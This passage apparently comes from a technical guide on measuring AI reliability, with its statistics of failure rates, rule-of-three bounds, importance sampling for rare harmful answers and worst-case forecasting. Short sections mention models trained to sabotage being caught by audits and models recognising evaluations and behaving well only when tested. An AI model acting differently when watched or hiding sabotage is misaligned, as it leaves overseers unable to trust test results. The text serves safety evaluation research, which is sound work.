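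There is less evidence on false positives. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's pre-release audit, in which a person works with an auditing agent. The audit identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. That is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and two benign models are too few to show that false positives are rare. An audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both of the tested ones a quarter of the time.

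### Reports of incidents

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm caused by AI systems in use, which can reveal failure modes that no test was designed to find. Pan and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte Australia report for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation.

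Because these collections seldom record exposure, Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes, not to estimate rates. They call for registries to publish exposure as well, such as the number of systems in use, task-hours or tool calls. Even then, some failures would be easier to notice than others. Anyone can look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist, but a hospital may never learn that its classifier missed a pneumonia.

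### How many kinds of failure are still missing?

New kinds of failure turn up less often as more traces are read. Pitre and colleagues recovered 80.8% of their detailed labels from 50 traces and 95.4% from 500. But these are percentages of the labels in their own collection, so they exclude any kind of failure that never occurred there.

A formula named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives an estimate that includes the unseen kinds:

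P(next failure is of a new kind) ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of failures seen

Suppose engineers examine 200 of the assistant's failures, chosen at random, and 14 kinds appear only once. The estimated share of all failures that are of kinds not yet seen is then 14 / 200, or 7%. This is because any of the 200 could have been examined last, and the last one would have been of a new kind only if no other failure in the sample was of the same kind, which is true of 14 of them. The assistant fails 20,000 times a day, so about 1,400 of those failures would be of kinds missing from the sample. The formula doesn't show whether those 1,400 belong to two kinds or to 200.

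*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this estimate into software testing from ecology, where biologists use it to judge how many species they have missed. In software, a "species" can be, for instance, a path that inputs take through a program. Böhme tested six programs for a combined 8.2 months with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate can be useful even when testing finds no errors, as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. The bound holds if every error counts as a new species, because an error then can't be more likely than a new species. With a million inputs and 20 species seen only once, the bound would be 0.002%.

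The bound applies only to inputs from the same fuzzer, and the 7% applies only to failures that arise in the same way as the 200. The estimate can easily mislead if testers search in one direction. If they find 800 more ways to trigger a failure they have already seen several times, it drops to 14 / 1,000, or 1.4%, although they have looked nowhere new. Böhme's fuzzer also built new inputs on earlier ones, and his estimates held up, but people attacking an assistant may concentrate their efforts much more heavily. The source of the failures also matters. When Li and colleagues applied their finished list to 69 failures from later research papers, 68 fitted, though some catch-all types helped. Cemri and colleagues' list did much worse on GitHub, where the failures came from a different source.

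A new model, tool or group of users can introduce kinds of failure that could not have occurred before, so engineers need to start a new count after a major change. The estimate also depends on how annotators define a "kind" of failure. If a second annotator decides that seven of the 14 rare failures are variants of common ones, the estimate falls from 7% to 3.5%.

The estimate can also be low when there is a serious gap, because the formula doesn't account for severity. The assistant's ten file deletions a day cause most of its harm but make up only one in 2,000 of its failures. A random sample of 200 failures has about a 10% chance of including any of these deletions.

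## How much testing shows that failures are rare?

The assistant deletes a file in about one of every 100,000 requests. Engineers who try 200 requests and see no deletions learn almost nothing about that failure, but they would learn a good deal from seeing none in 300,000. The arithmetic is simple, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold for AI systems.

### The rule of three

Suppose each test fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* tests pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the luckier a clean record would be. For a bound with 95% confidence, engineers find the value of *p* at which a clean record has a probability of only 5%:

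(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* tests without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass all *n* tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before testing.

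Only cases where the failure could have happened count as tests. Model B can miss a pneumonia only on a scan that shows one, and the hospital sees 50 of those a day. The hospital would need six days of these scans without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1%, and 600 days to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. The assistant gets 30,000 requests in 43 minutes, but a person would need 500 hours to check the answers at one minute each. A judge model could check them faster. If it caught only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to 3/(0.8*n*), or 1 in 8,000.

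A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 30,000 tests only supports a claim that the rate is below 1 in 6,300. Testers also have to fix the number of tests in advance. If they keep testing after each failure until the results look good, they will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time. Good systems will also often fail a test that allows no failures. A system that fails once in 20,000 uses, half the target rate of 1 in 10,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure.

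### AI prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its software prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect or an escalation.

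Finding no errors in 100 patients would put an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, and finding none in 500 would lower it to 0.6%. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so finding no errors in all 600 would lower the bound to 0.5%. The bound would fall much more slowly in the third stage, because 1,000 more patients would add only about 100 routine reviews.

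To move to the pilot's next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Five disagreements in the first 100 cases would meet the agreement target, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of recommendations in earlier real-world cases. At a 4% disagreement rate, the chance of 100 cases in a row without a disagreement is under 2%. Some disagreements will reflect physicians' preferences, and physicians can also agree with a bad recommendation.

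The zero-failure bound fits serious adverse events better, since the target for those is zero. But a bound of 3%, or even 0.6%, gives little reassurance about serious harm from an acne cream. Most of the reassurance must come from other sources, and Nolla points to decades of clinical evidence on acne treatment.

### Where testing runs out

For very rare failures, the required number of tests becomes impractical. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than human drivers'. Kalra and Paddock, who did the analysis for RAND, started from the 32,719 people who died on US roads in 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles.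 A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

Rates of less severe failures are easier to bound because those failures happen more often. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles, which is more than that but only about 2% of the distance needed to support the claim about deaths. Waymo's cars have driven much farther since. During some of the 6.1 million miles, a trained operator was in the car and might have prevented a crash by taking over. Waymo therefore simulated what would have happened without each takeover and reported the simulated collisions along with the real ones.

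Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies of the system at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

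Reliability growth models extrapolate the improvement as engineers fix each fault they find, but this approach can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experimental program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. To meet the requirement, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

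Progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also worked out what a clean record implies for someone with no prior knowledge of the system:

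P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*)

where *t₀* is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An operator who wants 95% confidence can count on only the next 53.

These calculations are most discouraging for software that runs continuously, such as flight control, which may process ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli found that a system that receives one input a day, which testers could run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement. An X-ray classifier gets far fewer inputs than a flight controller, and a computer can run it on stored scans much faster than patients arrive. But as Butler and Finelli point out, somebody also has to check whether each output is correct, and that often takes longer than running the program. For the classifier, checking requires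 enough pneumonia scans with trustworthy labels. Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of tests through importance sampling, which concentrates tests where failures are common and reweights the results.

### What earlier evidence adds

Before testing starts, engineers already know how they built the system, and they may have years of experience with its predecessor. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this knowledge without assuming more than the engineers are willing to claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies it to driverless cars.

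Suppose that, before testing, engineers are 90% confident that some failure of the assistant happens at most once in a million requests. They make no claim about the other 10%. They want to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The method takes the least favourable possibility consistent with their claim: a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in a million, and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. A much higher rate would be less of a worry, because the tests would probably expose it. After *n* clean tests, Bayes' rule gives

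confidence = 0.9(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 7,500 clean tests, a quarter of the 30,000 that the rule of three requires. The formula is conservative about everything except the engineers' starting confidence, which strongly affects how many tests they need. At 50%, they would need about 29,700 tests, and at 95% they would need none.

Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical that software developers could justify a high probability of success for a new system. If a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But success in this example means a failure rate of at most one in a million, and showing that would take about 3 million requests without a failure for each of the eight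 earlier systems. The new system would also have to resemble them, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

A clean test record becomes weaker evidence after the system is repaired, because the repair can introduce a new fault worse than the one it removed. Retraining an AI model every few months weakens its earlier test record in the same way.

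### Failures that come in clusters

The rule of three treats every test as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose engineers write 300 requests and have a language model rephrase each one 100 times, which gives 30,000 tests. If all the versions of a request pass or fail together, the engineers have really run 300 tests, and a clean record bounds the failure rate at 1%, not 1 in 10,000. Usually the versions are only partly alike. A standard approximation for the effective number of tests is

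*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

where *m* is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the 30,000 tests to about 2,750 and loosens the bound to roughly 1 in 900. Several scans from one patient raise the same difficulty for the X-ray classifier.

Field data cluster as well. In their reanalysis of California's self-driving tests, Pan and colleagues looked at whether the rate of disengagements fell between December 2017 and November 2019. They modelled each company's monthly count as a Poisson variable, the usual choice for independent events, with an average proportional to the miles driven:

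average count in month *t* = miles in month *t* × exp(α + β*t*)

A negative β means that disengagements per mile fall over time. Waymo's β was −0.021, a fall of about 2% a month, with a standard error of 0.011. The estimate was nearly twice its standard error, which looks like weak evidence of improvement.

In a Poisson model, however, the variance of the counts equals their average, and the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice their average. Pan and colleagues measured this excess variance, called overdispersion, with a ratio, φ, that should be close to 1 if the Poisson model fits. They then multiplied each standard error by the square root of φ. This raised Waymo's standard error to 0.016, so its apparent improvement could easily have been due to chance.

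| Company | Disengagements | φ | β | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Clustering doesn't always change the conclusion. Pony AI's counts were the most overdispersed of the four, but its rate fell so steeply that the improvement is still clear after the correction. Zoox drove too few miles for us to conclude much from its flat trend.

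The correction allows for the extra variation but doesn't explain it. The variation might arise because a company sent its cars onto harder routes for a few months or replaced part of its fleet. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) uses the same state reports. These list each car's disengagements and monthly mileage, so analysts can also look for differences between cars.

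### Running an agent more than once

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a single run of each task can't show how dependable it is. Researchers therefore repeat each task and report an all-of-*k* score, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all *k* runs. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, the agent succeeds five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

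An agent with a 90% average can still have an all-of-five score above 59%. If it always fails the same tenth of its tasks and always completes the rest, its all-of-five score is also 90%.

| | Fails 10% of runs on every task | Always fails the same 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five | 99.999% | 90% |
| Five successes in five | 59% | 90% |

If developers report only whether an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts, the erratic agent looks nearly perfect. This is a poor measure for an agent that issues refunds, though it may be reasonable for writing code if a programmer can test five drafts and keep the best. Pan and colleagues would also count a run as a success only if it leaves stored data in the right state and has no side effects elsewhere.

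Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on two benchmarks: 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. For each task, they calculated the share of successful runs, *p̂*, and scored the agent's consistency as (2*p̂* − 1)². An agent gets 1 for five successes or five failures, 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so its results could vary only because of things like rounding differences and changes in server load.

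Consistency was still low across all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. The researchers also made tools fail at random and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many did worse with the reworded instructions.

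Five runs can reveal that an agent is erratic, but they are far too few to establish that it is dependable. By the exact version of the zero-failure formula, five successes out of five show only that the agent's failure rate on that task is below 45%. The 130 runs on τ-bench are also not 130 independent tests of customer service, because they cover only 26 tasks. The original set had 50, but earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys. Including the faulty tasks made most agents look less accurate and less well calibrated than they were.

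### When tests differ from use

Every bound in this section holds only for inputs like those in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that test data can predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs the software will get in operation. They noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A representative set of tests also becomes less representative as the incoming data drift.

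Tests of language models can also differ from ordinary use because the model detects that it is being tested, as may happen in a Petri audit. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reports increased signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. These signs don't prove that its behaviour changed, but they weaken the case for treating test results as a sample of ordinary use.

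Suppose a model recognises 90% of 30,000 tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 3,000 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so a result with no failures bounds the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the results give no bound. Engineers can't fully correct for this by discarding the tests in which the model's written reasoning mentions an evaluation, because it may recognise others without mentioning it.

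## How can failures too rare for testing be estimated?

A one-in-a-million failure sounds negligible, but an assistant that answers a million requests a day will fail that way once a day on average. The chance of at least one such failure on a given day is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and over three days it is 95%. Ordinary testing can't easily measure a rate this low. The zero-failure bound would take 3 million clean requests and would give only an upper limit. To estimate the rate itself with a standard error of 10%, testers would need to see about 100 failures, which would take 100 million requests.

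### Unusual inputs and unusual outputs

A failure can be rare because the requests that cause it are rare. It can also be rare because an ordinary request leads to a bad answer only once in a long while, since a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. The overall rate combines the two:

P(failure) = Σₓ P(*x*) × P(failure | *x*)

where *x* is a request. If one request in a million always fails and the rest never do, the overall rate is one in a million. The rate is the same if every request has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Engineers might fix the first problem by finding the bad requests and blocking them, but in the second case there is no particular request to block.

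### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. Engineers sample answers from an altered copy of the model that fails often, and scale down each failure according to how much more likely the copy was to produce it. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the original model writes answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the altered copy does. Let *F*(*y*) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if not. Then

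P(failure) = Σ *p*(*y*) *F*(*y*) = Σ *q*(*y*) × [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)] × *F*(*y*)

Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*y*) leaves the sum unchanged but lets engineers treat it as an average over the altered copy's answers. They give each failure in their sample a weight of *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*), add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers sampled. They can calculate both probabilities exactly because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. The altered copy must be able to produce every failure that the original can.

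Suppose the assistant occasionally misspells "flour" as "flower" in a pancake recipe. For simplicity, it can do so in only two ways.

| Failure | Original model | Altered copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plain flower" | 8 in a million | 10% | 0.00008 |
| "wheat flower" | 2 in a million | 10% | 0.00002 |

The true failure rate is 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 answers from the altered copy include 104 with "plain flower" and 97 with "wheat flower", the estimate is

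(104 × 0.00008 + 97 × 0.00002) / 1,000 = 0.0000103

which is within 3% of the true rate. The standard error of such an estimate is about 8%. Sampling from the original model would take about 17 million answers to do as well, and 1,000 answers from it would have a 99% chance of containing no misspelling at all.

The best altered copy would make every kind of failure more likely by the same factor, so that all the weights were equal. This is hard for long answers because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models differ by 10% at each of 50 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of 117.

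### Rare harmful answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers. They first showed how much a test with only one answer per request can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the safety training, and used a judge model to decide which answers were harmful.

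| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For the single answer, each model always chose its most likely next token. For the other 10,000, it chose tokens with the usual randomness. A request counted toward Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% if even one of those 10,000 answers was harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that most of its answers were harmful. But a user who keeps resending such a request could eventually get a harmful answer.

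Angell and colleagues then made altered copies that gave harmful answers more often. Their importance sampling estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With this method, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

The comparison is little help in checking estimates below that level. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, an ordinary sample of 10,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. The comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues report some estimates far below one in a million, which they had no independent way to check.

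Each estimate also applies only to one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training, and some probabilities shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when users word the same request differently.

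### Events as rare as one in a billion

To test importance sampling on much rarer events, researchers need events whose true probabilities they can find another way. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) mostly used a harmless event: whether a particular token appears in the next 10 to 50 tokens a model writes. At every step, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, including those it doesn't choose. Researchers can add up the target token's probabilities until it first appears, then average the totals over many ordinary runs. This gives the event's true probability quite precisely, even if the model never writes the token.

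Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model for each event, making the event more likely but penalising the copy for moving too far from the original. They tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), both tiny by current standards.

One group of tests on GPT-2 Small used 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Training the copy takes a lot of compute, but even with that included, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for single-token events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion.

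A factor of ten is a loose standard, because an event with a true probability of 1 in 30 million could be estimated at 1 in 3 million or 1 in 300 million and still meet it. The gains were also much smaller for events that required three tokens, at most 35-fold with training included. For one three-token event with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, the method used more than twice as much computing as ordinary sampling, because training the copy took more computing than it saved.

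Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a sampler that repeatedly changes part of an answer and favours changes that bring it closer to the rare event, without training a copy. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their single-token events, it worked well for moderately rare ones but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Small changes can easily fail to reach an unusual answer very different from the starting one.

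### When the altered copy misses the main route

Importance sampling can also give a badly wrong estimate without any warning. Suppose another altered copy of the recipe assistant writes "wheat flower" 30% of the time but "plain flower" only once in 100,000 answers. Most of the original model's errors are "plain flower", so the copy almost never produces the original's most common error.

A sample of 1,000 answers from this copy has a 99% chance of containing no "plain flower", in which case the estimate will be about 2 in a million, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 1% of samples, a single "plain flower" with a weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 800 in a million, 80 times the true rate. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many samples. But an engineer who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate that is much too low.

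That sample would not look suspicious, because it would contain about 300 failures, all with the same weight, just as the best possible altered copy would produce. Yang and colleagues use the spread of the weights to guide training, but they warn that the spread can't show whether the copy has missed a route that never appears in the sample.

One cause is a training signal that covers only part of the failure. Suppose engineers want to estimate how often the assistant destroys a user's files, and they train a copy to issue more delete commands. The copy may rarely destroy files by overwriting them, even if the original model overwrites files more often than it deletes them. Yang and colleagues recommend a signal that covers every important way the failure can happen, even if it also covers harmless behaviour. The harmless cases waste samples, but leaving out an important type of failure can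 make the estimate far too low.

### Sampling only the original model

Weighted ensemble sampling uses the original model rather than an altered copy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method from physics simulations. The model writes many answers in parallel, and the software pauses at intervals to devote more of the remaining computation to the promising ones.

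Suppose the model has started eight answers, each with a weight of 1/8, and one of them seems to be heading towards the failure. The software replaces that answer with four copies, each with a weight of 1/32, and lets the model finish each copy differently. It keeps four of the other seven answers, chosen at random, and gives each a weight of 7/32, so the weights still add up to 1. Each of the four copies that ends in the failure adds 1/32 to the estimate.

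The software groups unfinished answers by the model's internal features at first and later by a score for how closely the text resembles the failure. Poor grouping doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes the method inefficient. When Liu and colleagues grouped answers at random, 91% of runs found no failures and gave an estimate of zero.

Their main test used a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts from a particular opening. The best versions of the method offered a modest gain, needing about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. The standard deviation of individual estimates was larger than their average. That average was closer to the reference value than the averages from two rival methods, including Angell and colleagues'. But the reference value came from about a million stories generated by ordinary sampling, only 13 of which were toxic,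 so its standard error was about 28%, too large to show which average was the most accurate.

Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story so that more than six times as many stories met it, and reused the samples they already had. The two rival methods gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on stories that met the old definition. Three of the four versions of weighted ensemble sampling were off by about 2% or less.

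### Searching for rare inputs

Researchers applied rare-event methods to simulated driving in 2018 and to image classifiers in 2019. In 2024, Wu and Hilton studied how often a random input would make a small language model choose one particular token next. The model always chose its most likely token, so only the input determined whether that particular token was chosen.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the weaknesses of Wu and Hilton's methods. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Another method split the model's internal features for each input into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 inputs gave a million combinations. This avoided estimates of zero but tended to overestimate the chance of rare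 events. It also treated the two parts as independent, which they often aren't.

When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, their method, which also works on internal features, was more accurate than the older one on two of three small models and about equal on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A team deciding whether to release a system might prefer the older method, since an underestimate could lead it to release something dangerous, while a team with too many possible failures to investigate might prefer the less biased one.

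*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates error rates on benchmarks where models rarely make mistakes. It uses a small number of initial runs to learn which kinds of input are prone to failure, then uses importance sampling to test those kinds more often. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models with error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.01%, ordinary sampling would need about 100 million tests to be that precise.

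### Models seen only through their outputs

Many of these methods require access to a model's weights or internal features, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only the model's answers. The method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones, a technique engineers developed to estimate the chance that a structure fails.

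One of their tests measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model released in February 2026, produced at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. They started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest outputs, all above 878 tokens. They then varied those prompts to get a new set of 1,000 that all passed 878 tokens, and again kept the top tenth, which passed 1,719. A third round raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens. In the last set, about a third of the outputs reached 20,000, so the estimate was

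0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. With the same number of purely random prompts, they could have expected only one or two outputs of that length. For another commercial model, GPT-5.4, the estimate was about 1 in 76.

Users would not see these rates, because the prompts were synthetic strings of 40 tokens that software built from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of the first set. Using a different model to build the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. The results are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts. In four configurations, the average estimate agreed with ordinary sampling, but Eshra and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the method is accurate for events rarer than those they could check.

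The method also needs a score that rises gradually as the failure gets closer. Output length works well because an output of 8,118 tokens is partway to 20,000. A file deletion either happens or doesn't, so engineers would have to find a way to measure how close the assistant came to deleting a file.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

None of this directly gives the risk from a large number of varied requests, some of which will be worse than anything in the test set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that risk by extrapolating from the worst requests in a small test. The method has four steps.

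1. **Measure each request.** Engineers estimate the probability *p* that each test request produces the failure. They can do this even if the model's first answer to every request was fine.
2. **Transform the probabilities.** They convert each *p* to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. **Fit a line.** They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of requests with a score above *ψ*.
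4. **Extrapolate.** For *n* requests, they set *S* to 1/*n*, which gives a forecast score for the worst request of *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. They then convert this score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern in their scores but haven't proved that it must hold.

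If engineers test 1,000 requests, the ten highest scores cover roughly the range from the worst 1 in 100 to the worst 1 in 1,000. The first two rows below are invented measurements, and the last two extend the line through them.

| Rank of request | Score | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
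| Worst 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

No request in the test had more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, but the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to have about a 1 in 60 chance.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 34% of the worst-request forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

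The average error across those settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Each forecast comes from a line fitted to only ten scores, so a different random set of test requests can change it considerably. In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword, and the forecasts remained accurate. Importance sampling could reduce the computation such tests need.

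A forecast for the worst request is not a forecast for all of them together. If *pᵢ* is the chance that request *i* fails, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

This quantity can be high even when no single request is especially risky, as with the million requests at the start of this section. Jones and colleagues also forecast it, again with smaller errors than the log-normal method.

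All these forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Angell and colleagues forecast the worst request in a similar way, using a random 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%. Most of the "unseen" requests were therefore probably new wordings of requests in the 30%. A new group of users, or attackers who learn from their failed attempts, could produce much worse requests than these forecasts predict.

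### Mistaken judges and unknown failures

A judge model's mistakes matter much more when the failure is rare. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Out of a million answers, it will flag the harmful one and about 100 harmless ones, so the rate of flagged answers will be about 100 times the true rate of harm, even if it is measured perfectly. If the judge never flags a certain kind of harm, the estimate will leave that kind out. Taking more samples fixes neither problem. Engineers can correct a judge's results with human labels, but people would have to check tens of thousands of harmless answers to measure such a rare error.

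The methods are also largely untested on agents. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first, and Yang and colleagues studied outputs of at most 50 tokens. An agent may write thousands of tokens in one task, and each token adds another ratio to the importance weight. Its behaviour also depends on what users and tools send back, so engineers would have to simulate those responses realistically.

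Finally, engineers have to define a failure, using a word, a score or a judge, before they can estimate its probability. The sampled failures may reveal unexpected routes to that failure, but a failure mode that nobody has listed or observed will not get an estimate.

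## How does software recognise inputs unlike its training data?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. A hospital, for example, could send flagged scans straight to a radiologist. Engineers can set the threshold using normal inputs, meaning those from the same source as the training data. To flag 5% of normal scans, they set the threshold just above the scores of the other 95%.

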